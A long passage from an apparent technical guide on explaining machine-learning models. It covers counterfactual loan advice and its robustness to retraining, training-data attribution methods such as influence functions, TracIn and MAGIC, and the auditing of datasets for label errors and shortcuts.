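| More savings would also be enough | The model approves balances from $14,000 to $15,000 but refuses higher ones |
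| The advice will still hold at 34 | The model requires $20,000 from anyone over 33 |
| Similar applicants need a similar change | The model requires $25,000 from anyone who earns less than $50,000 |

A complex model can learn rules like these, though nobody would write them on purpose. A random forest combines many trees that split at different values, so its score can rise and fall with small changes in the input, leaving small regions of approval surrounded by refusals. Günther and colleagues show a random forest that refuses an applicant again if they work more hours than the counterfactual recommends.

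A counterfactual is called stable if it lies inside a box, meaning a range for each feature, where the model approves everyone. It is stable around the input if the applicant lies inside a box where the model refuses everyone but would approve each of them after the same change. A counterfactual is informative, in the sense of the previous section, if it has at least one of these properties, and uninformative otherwise. The boxes can be tiny, so the bank has to tell applicants how large they are, which is one purpose of explanation cards.

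A lender can also make the first assumption hold by training the model so that more savings never lower the score. Barocas and colleagues explain why this matters for people who can't hit a target exactly. Without this constraint, a model might favour applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waited too long would lose the benefit.

### Changing the score or changing the outcome

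Suppose the applicant with high income and high debt borrows from her brother to pay off the bank debts the lender can see. Her recorded debt is now low, so her score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But she owes as much as before and is probably no more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores.

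Researchers call a change gaming if it reverses the model's decision without changing the real outcome, and improvement if it changes that outcome. A standard counterfactual search can't tell them apart because it only checks the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes advice that leads to acceptance without improvement as a recommendation to fool the predictor. Recourse means a change that a person can make to get a better decision later. The paper's method looks for the least demanding action that would make the good outcome itself likely enough. For a loan, that outcome is repayment rather than approval.

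Recommending changes that make an applicant more likely to repay requires knowledge of what causes repayment, which the model doesn't contain and most lenders don't have. A lender without that knowledge can still drop recommendations that are obviously easy to game.

### When the model changes before the applicant returns

The lender may retrain its model while the applicant is saving. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals still reverse the decision after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for people with unfavourable predictions. They then tested each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. Some versions had new random starting weights, some used resampled, added or deleted data, and others had a different architecture or slightly altered parameters.

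Counterfactuals from the 2017 method still worked for only 52.1% of the changed models on HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit, and for 58.6% to 67.8% on the other three datasets, even though retraining on resampled data changed only 4.9% of the networks' predictions on average. The counterfactuals probably failed this often because a nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary can put it back on the wrong side.

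Robust methods look for counterfactuals that will survive such shifts. BetaRCE, for example, trains 32 models on resampled data and looks for a change that works for most of them. These are some of the results on HELOC:

| Method | Still valid after a model change | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest approved training example | 83.1% | 0.858 |
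| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |

Most of the robust methods require input changes about twice as large as the 2017 method does. APΔS requires smaller ones but is less dependable. It tests counterfactuals against small random changes to the network's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, its counterfactuals remained valid after 94% of such changes but only 11% of retrainings with new starting weights. It did better on HELOC, possibly because it allowed for parameter changes about six times as large there.

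Real updates may be harsher than these tests, which did not use data from a later period. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) finds that even counterfactuals from RobX can degrade substantially as the data drift. Updating the counterfactuals prevented most of the loss, but an applicant who has already spent a year following the old advice may not be able to use the new version. Published results also call for some caution. In *RecourseBench* (2026), only 36 of 72 reproduced figures for a robust method called ROAR (unrelated to "remove and retrain") came within 15% of the originals.

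Advice can also stop working once people follow it. Suppose the lender has 100 past borrowers with high income and low debt, of whom 80 repaid. It advises 300 applicants with high income and high debt to reduce their debt, and they all do so by moving it off the record. The lender approves them, but they still repay at their old rate of 50%. The group recorded as having high income and low debt now has 400 borrowers, of whom 230 repaid, so the retrained model gives it a score of 0.575. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender will refuse the next applicant who follows the advice, along with people whose debt was always low. If reducing their debt had raised the 300 borrowers' repayment rate to 80%, the score would have stayed at 0.8.

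König, Fokkema and colleagues tested this effect in simulations in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025). In one simulation, based on college grade data, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals by nearly 80%. The acceptance rate of people who had followed improvement-focused advice did not change in any setting. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the 80% drop is a severe case rather than a typical one.

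Improvement-focused advice can also fail in theory if the people who receive it are worse risks in ways the features don't record. König and colleagues construct a case where the updated model rejects everyone with the recommended profile once a fifth of its data comes from people who followed the advice.

A lender could avoid the problem for individual applicants by promising to honour its advice even if the model changes. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors argued that the law should treat counterfactuals as promises of this kind. A lender bound by its advice would lose money if people could game it, so it would have a reason to recommend real improvements.

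### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual, or "even if," explanation describes a change that would not alter the decision. In the loan model, an applicant with low income and high debt would be refused even if her debt were low, so she shouldn't expect paying it off to be enough. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of someone who is refused a $70,000 loan and would have been refused even if they had asked for $10,000. This suggests the amount was not the main obstacle. After an approval, the same kind of explanation can show a customer how much more they could have borrowed.

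Aryal and Keane's method adds a feature, such as a fair credit score, that helps explain why the decision would stay the same. They showed 15 people explanations with and without this feature and asked which would be more useful to the customer. Participants chose the longer version in 69% of cases for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show that the added feature helped anyone understand the model or make a better decision.

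## Tracing a prediction to training examples

Attributions and counterfactuals explain an applicant's score in terms of her own features. A lender can also explain the score by pointing to past borrowers, which researchers call example-based explanation. The term has three meanings, which can be distinguished using five numbers.

Suppose five past drivers cost an insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $3,000 in claims. The insurer's model predicts the mean, $1,000, for every new driver. One new driver turns out to cost $800.

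| Question | Past driver |
|---|---|
| Who is most similar to the new driver? | The one who cost 8 |
| Who is most typical? | The one who cost 6, with the smallest total distance to the others |
| Whose removal would change the prediction most? | The one who cost 30, because the mean would fall to 5 |

Typical examples, or prototypes, summarise a dataset rather than explain a prediction. The other two kinds concern a prediction, and people often confuse the two.

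### Similar examples

The simplest way to find similar examples is to measure the distance between inputs. This has the same problem with units as counterfactuals, and the distance between two photographs' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar they are. With a neural network, developers can instead use its internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for an input. They run every training example through the network once and store the lists. To explain a new prediction, they compute the list for its input and find the training examples whose lists are closest.

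The neighbours show which cases the network treats as similar, but not which cases shaped the prediction. In the earlier example of ten past borrowers with the same features as the loan applicant, deleting one who repaid lowered her score, but deleting one who defaulted would raise it from 0.5 to 5/9. All ten are equally close to her, so a list of neighbours can't show this difference in effect.

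Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared two models that both recognised a photograph of a fish. One worked much like a nearest-neighbour rule, and training images with similar pixels affected its prediction most. The other was a neural network, and some of the training images that helped it most were of dogs that it treated as very different from the fish, because examples of one class can help a network distinguish it from another.

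Neighbours are therefore the actual basis of a prediction only if the model uses them to compute it. The tabular foundation model described earlier does this, because its predictions are weighted averages of past outcomes.

### Influence functions

For a small model, a lender can measure each example's effect by retraining without it. If training takes a second, testing 10,000 examples takes less than three hours. For larger models, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

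influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, x is the case to explain, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how the loss on an example changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is a table of the average training loss's second derivatives, which describe how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. The result is the rate at which the loss on x changes as z gets more weight. Each of the n training examples starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing one changes its weight by −1/n.

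The insurer's model has one parameter, its prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the driver who cost 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, and H is 1. The prediction therefore rises at a rate of 20 as this driver gets more weight, and removing the driver should change it by about −20/5 = −4. The true change is −5, because removing the driver raises each remaining driver's weight from 1/5 to 1/4. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 10,000 drivers it would be about 0.01% of the true change.

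The estimate for the loss is much worse. A prediction of 10 is 2 too high for the new driver who cost 8, so by the formula, lowering it by 4 would cut the loss by 2 × 4 = 8. But the loss is only 2, and removing the outlier raises it to 4.5 because the prediction falls past 8 to 5. A first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate, so it is reliable only for small changes.

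The Hessian, H, accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain a parameter. Suppose the lender has 40 past borrowers and uses the scores of the four groups as parameters, and ten of the borrowers have high income and high debt. H for the score for this last group is 10/40, or 0.25, and the formula estimates that deleting a repayer would lower the score by 0.05, compared with a true decrease of 0.056. If the group had only two borrowers, one of whom repaid, H would be 0.05 and the estimated decrease would be 0.25, compared with a true decrease of 0.5. The formula correctly gives each borrower more influence in the smaller group, but it underestimates the increase.

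For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating its effect on one gradient at a time, using steps that each take about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example.

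Influence functions can still find faults that other checks miss. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, so the model wrongly classified many children in the test data. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child's prediction, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

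### An insurer that kept finding outliers

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organisations about deployed explanations. More than half preferred influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one had deployed them. Organization F, which explains risk models in insurance, wanted to show customers how it priced similar drivers, but the Hessian made influence functions too slow to compute. When the firm let the calculation finish anyway, many of the influential drivers were outliers who were influential for every customer.

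The five-driver model has the same problem in an extreme form. It makes the same prediction for everybody, so the driver who cost 30 is the main explanation for every customer. In more complex models, the formula still multiplies by ∇L(z), which tends to be large for examples the model fits badly.

Organization F also wanted to find similar drivers, but influence functions identify drivers whose removal from the training data would change the prediction. A search for neighbours would probably have served customers better, as long as the firm didn't describe those neighbours as the cause of the premium.

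Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) proposed *RelatIF*, which divides each training example's influence by the size of its effect on the whole model. They tested it on a network that classifies small photographs, listing the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different examples with ordinary influence functions, compared with about 26,430 with RelatIF. RelatIF's examples were also more typical, in that the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.93, compared with 0.51 for the examples from ordinary influence functions.

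The drawback of RelatIF is that the examples it picks have less effect on the model. In a test on handwritten digits, removing its top example changed the model about a tenth as much as removing the top example picked by ordinary influence functions. RelatIF therefore suits a customer who wants a relevant comparison, but it is a poor choice for an engineer looking for the record that distorted the model.

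### Following the training run or repeating it

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which needs no Hessian. Ideally, it would add up how much the loss on x fell each time training used z. In practice, it uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

TracIn(z, x) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, x)

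The sum is over the checkpoints, wᵢ denotes the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the training step size around that time. A positive total means z helped.

Suppose the insurer saved one checkpoint early, when the model predicted 0, and one at the end, when it predicted 10. For the new driver who cost 8, the outlier's gradient product is (−30) × (−8) = 240 at the first checkpoint and (−20) × 2 = −40 at the second. With equal step sizes the total is positive, because the outlier first pulled the prediction up towards 8 and later past it. Retraining also shows that the outlier helped, whereas the influence function gave the wrong sign. But if the insurer had saved only the last checkpoint, TracIn would also have given the wrong sign.

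Pruthi and colleagues also object to defining an example's influence by what changes when it alone is removed. If a dataset contains two copies of a record, deleting one may change nothing even though the pair strongly affects the prediction. TracIn assigns influence to both copies. Its formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models use more complicated optimisers.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes exactly how each training example's weight affects a prediction. It fixes the order of the data and the random starting values, so that training always gives the same result, and then works backwards through every training step. Each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On a standard set of 50,000 small images, each prediction took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so explaining 1,000 predictions one by one would take more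 than ten days. Only someone who controls the training can use MAGIC, and they may have to modify the training so that small changes in the data have smooth effects.

The datamodels method retrains the black box many times on random subsets of its training data. A simple model, usually linear, then learns to predict the black box's output from which examples were in the subset, and its coefficients estimate each example's influence on that output.

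TRAK approximates this with far fewer training runs. It trains a few models, computes a gradient for every example, and compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection. It then solves a simpler problem on the compressed gradients.

Data Shapley divides credit among training examples the way SHAP divides it among features. It is usually used to value data, so it often divides the model's accuracy, but it can also divide a prediction. If an insurer with no data would predict 0, the drivers who cost 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 get about −2.2, −1.1, −0.1, 1.0 and 12.4, which add up to the prediction of 10. This calculation needs the prediction for all 32 subsets of the drivers. With 1,000 examples there are about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so practical versions sample subsets or estimate each example's contribution within a single training run.

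| Method | What it estimates | Main cost, for N training examples and n predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a representation | What the model treats as similar | One pass through the data, then a lookup per prediction |
| Influence functions | Effect of removal, judged from the final model | Approximating the Hessian, plus N + n gradients |
| TracIn | Contribution during training | N + n gradients per checkpoint |
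| MAGIC | Effect of removal on one particular training run | Three to five training runs per prediction |
| Datamodels | Average effect of removal over new training runs | Many training runs |
| TRAK | The same as datamodels, approximately | k models and k(N + n) gradients |
| Exact Data Shapley | Average contribution over all subsets | 2ᴺ training runs |

### How well the estimates predict retraining

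Koh and Liang's early results were encouraging. They removed each of the 100 most influential training examples for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes in loss. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

Later tests on larger networks remove a small random part of the data, retrain, and compare the predicted loss with the actual one. The score is the rank correlation over many such removals. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did this with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model:

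| Method | How it works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates the run in a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence functions with a compact Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence functions with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar gap. When they removed 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

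A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is too weak to support a claim that a particular record caused a particular decision. MAGIC's scores are accurate enough, but they only estimate how one training run would have gone without the record and with the same random choices. A lender that deletes the record and retrains from scratch will usually get different random choices. Averaging MAGIC's results over several runs would address this, but would take several times as much computation.

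The effect of removing many examples at once is harder to predict. If the insurer drops the drivers who cost 8 and 30, the mean falls by 6, but their influence estimates add up to a fall of only 3.6. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for such groups, which improved the correlations for linear models. MAGIC's accuracy also declines as the share of removed data approaches 20%.

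In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified a large, fixable source of error in methods that follow the training run. These methods assumed plain gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW, the most common optimiser. When the methods accounted for AdamW, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing training examples rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Large training steps make first-order estimates less accurate, and the errors add up over long runs.

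### Influence in language models

Tracing a language model's output is harder because both the model and its training data are huge. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the speed of influence methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. Each test covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens (word pieces). Some models train on trillions of tokens, more than ten million times as many.

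In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) slightly adjust a model to make its own output more or less likely, then look for training texts whose loss changes. This avoids the Hessian but still requires checking the loss on every candidate text.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find training sentences that contain the relevant grammatical construction or fact. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without those sentences. For what only the full model had learned, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for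 facts.

When one of the better methods traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for each fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. The sentences that didn't mention both may still have contributed to the prediction. The full model correctly predicted about 660 of the facts that its data supported. After the researchers filtered out the sentences that contained both names, along with many that contained one, the retrained model still correctly predicted about 400 of those facts. It may have learned them from indirect evidence, although the filter could also have missed some sentences.

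The text that states a fact may not be the text that made the model produce it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by shared words, was better than influence methods at finding texts that state a fact. Search is therefore the better choice for checking a claim, but changing what the model has learned requires finding the texts that caused its output.

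The most convincing way to show that training text caused a prediction is to remove the text and retrain the model. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved a seven-billion-parameter model's knowledge of hazardous biology during a short round of extra training. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

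Without such a test, people can choose whichever method suits them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick a method that supports a desired claim about data influence and ignore negative results from other methods. This would matter, for example, in a dispute over payment for training data.

### Matching text against the training data

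Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that avoids estimating influence and looks for exact copies. The Allen Institute for AI offers it to the public in its online Playground for OLMo, a family of language models with open training data. For the largest of the models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds every longest run of words in the response that also appears word for word in the training data.
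2. It keeps the runs that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs and duplicate documents.
5. It uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the developers sort the positions in the training text in advance by the text that follows each one, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average and needs no graphics processor. The method works for any language model, but the operator must have its full training data.

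A match proves that the words were in the training data, so the model could have learned them there. It also leads the reader to a document, often with a web address, where they can check the context. The developers say users should not treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. Training data contain many false statements, and a model can repeat them verbatim.

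One of their examples shows why a match in the training data doesn't establish what caused an output. While solving a competition problem, an OLMo model wrote a line giving the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210). The same line appears in its training data. The model may have memorised it, but a model that had learned the general formula would have written the same line. Deleting the matching document from the training data might not change the output, particularly if other documents contain the line.

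The lack of a match doesn't prove that a text is original, because changing a few words is enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name splits the code into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

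## Examining a dataset

Influence estimates help identify the training records that most affected a single prediction. A lender may also want to know what a whole dataset contains, for example before training a model on it or buying it from another firm. This involves counting what is in the dataset and finding the few hundred records most worth reading.

### What to count first

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test software for sorting documents. It has 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Their audit and a few other cases suggest this order of work:

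1. Establish the provenance, meaning where the records came from and who labelled them. The scanned pages came out of lawsuits against US tobacco companies and date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. The original release did not define its categories, so the auditors had to write criteria for what counts as a letter before they could check any labels. They also found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers.
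2. Count missing values for each feature, source and outcome. In a study of chest X-rays, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give the share of women at an Indiana hospital network as 57.3%. But that figure rests on only 1,122 of 3,807 images, because the sex of the other patients is missing.
3. Look for duplicates, especially between training and test data. About 35.2% of the test pages in the document dataset have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. If a model got all of those right from memory and 90% of the others right, its measured accuracy would be 93.5%. Several records of one person cause the same problem, so Zech and colleagues kept all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split wherever they had patient identifiers.
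4. Count records and outcomes in each subgroup. In the hospital readmission data described earlier, a simple count by age would have revealed that only four children were left. Small groups also give uncertain rates. If five of ten borrowers repaid, a 95% confidence interval for the group's repayment rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

The results belong in the dataset's datasheet, so that later users don't have to repeat the work.

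### Prototypes and criticisms

Counts only cover groups that somebody thought to count. Software can also pick a few prototypes, or typical records, for people to read. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone give too simple a picture. They add criticisms, which are records that the prototypes represent badly.

Their method chooses prototypes that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the prototypes and the full dataset:

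MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The x's are the n records, the z's are the m prototypes, and each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice of kernel equals 1 for identical records and is close to 0 for very different ones. The dataset fixes the first term. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many records, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

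Suppose 60% of a lender's past borrowers have high income and low debt, 30% have low income and high debt, and 10% have high income and high debt. If k is 1 for two borrowers of the same kind and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. With three prototypes, the best choice is two borrowers of the first kind and one of the second, which gives an MMD² of about 0.016, compared with 0.127 for one borrower of each kind.

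The best three prototypes therefore leave out the smallest group. To find criticisms, the software takes each record's average similarity to the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. The result is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 for the first kind, −0.03 for the second and 0.10 for the third. The third is furthest from zero, so the criticism is a borrower with high income and high debt. An extra term keeps the search from returning several nearly identical criticisms.

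Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so the software adds one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, the resulting set achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

The evidence that criticisms help people is weak. In a pilot study described in Jitkrittum's slides on the paper (2017), four participants assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random photographs and 56% with all the photographs. With so few participants, the difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

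*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight. In the example, choosing one borrower of each kind and weighting them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would reduce the MMD to zero, and a reader could see from the weights how common each kind is.

### Finding wrong labels

A record can look typical and still have the wrong label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find such records using any model that predicts probabilities:

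1. Get a predicted probability for every record from a model that did not train on that record. The usual way is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model gives that label among the records that carry it.
3. Flag a record if its probability for some other label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, the one with the highest probability counts as the likely true label.

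Suppose the records labelled "default" have an average predicted default probability of 0.7, which the software uses as a threshold. The software flags a record labelled "repaid" for review if its default probability is 0.85, but not if it is 0.65, even though the model predicts in both cases that default is more likely than repayment. Setting each label's threshold from the data adjusts for models that are overconfident about some labels.

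A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, and with loans it often won't be. In the loan model from earlier, with equally many borrowers of each kind and scores that match the true repayment rates, the thresholds are about 0.65 for default and 0.57 for repayment. Even if every label were correct, the method would flag seven out of every 40 borrowers, five who unexpectedly repaid and two who unexpectedly defaulted. Confident learning works better where the input determines the label, as in a photograph of a dog. A lender should check flagged records against payment histories before deleting any, because the model needs to learn from correctly labeled but unexpected outcomes.

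The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. That assumption would be false if one branch made most of the errors.

The extra training takes time, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) questions whether confident learning needs predictions from models that have not seen the record. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a faster audit that uses only the finished model. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while the four additional models that confident learning needed took about 23 minutes on a graphics processor. When the label errors mostly ran in one direction, it also separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning did in every run.

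### Error rates in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning on ten popular test sets and had people check the flagged labels. Five crowd workers looked at each item and said whether they saw the given label, the label the model suggested, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. Six of the ten results were:

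| Test set | Content | Flagged labels confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. These rates are minimums because nobody had checked the unflagged labels. Experts then reviewed nearly 2,000 ImageNet photographs, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since only 11% of photographs were flagged, the true error rate would be close to 20%, and confident learning would have found only about a quarter of the errors.

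Much of that 20% depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the errors the experts found among unflagged photographs were pictures showing two labelled things, such as the given object and another one. Without these cases, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports two human relabellings of all 50,000 photographs, which put the error rate at 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of photographs.

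Confident learning misses errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. The document dataset is an extreme case. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels, from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. Yet the best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, the model must match a wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test pages.

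### Dataset maps

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) finds doubtful records by tracking a model's predictions during training. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, the method saves the probability that the model gives to each record's label. A record's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. The map plots confidence against variability.

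| Probability of the record's label after four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Easy to learn |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Hard to learn |

Most records are usually easy for a model to learn, and wrong labels tend to be concentrated among the hard ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in a set of language puzzles and retrained the model, its confidence in the labels of those records fell. They then used confidence to identify suspect labels in the original data, and two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. The two judged 67% of the suspect records to be wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest. On a second dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%.

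The ambiguous records can be the most useful for training. A model trained only on the most variable third of the puzzles scored 87.6% on a test from another source, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all of them. On puzzles from the original source, the model trained on a third did slightly worse, scoring 78.7% compared with 79.7%.

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions kept changing during training, not that the outcome is unpredictable. Half of borrowers with high income and high debt repay, so a well-trained model would settle on 0.5 for them and their variability would be low. Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise found that disagreement between human labellers was associated with low model confidence, and that variability added little information once confidence was known.

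The map also depends on the model, so a record may change regions with a different model. A large network may eventually memorise wrong labels, which raises its confidence in them. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that people can instead draw the map for held-out records by scoring them after every epoch.

Records that models always get wrong may be mislabelled, rather than difficult cases that a better model would solve. Guo tested this on the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong. Among those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object where no classifier named anything in the picture.

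### Searching for shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task. A dataset can contain shortcuts even when all its labels are correct.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so recognising the hospital system helped a lot in predicting the label. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

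A second network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Some images showed a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most individual regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

These facts show that the network could have used the hospital, not that it did. To test this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided:

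| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label, the network scored higher on data from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on data from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The original network had also learned something about the disease, since its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai data alone.

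Using data from one hospital would not remove the problem. A network could distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error, and the two had different pneumonia rates. The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

Attributions can reveal a shortcut if it is confined to one part of an image. An O'Reilly book chapter describes an X-ray model that failed in practice. Integrated gradients highlighted pen marks that radiologists had drawn on the training images. Attributions are less helpful when a shortcut is spread over the whole image, such as the hospital's traces.

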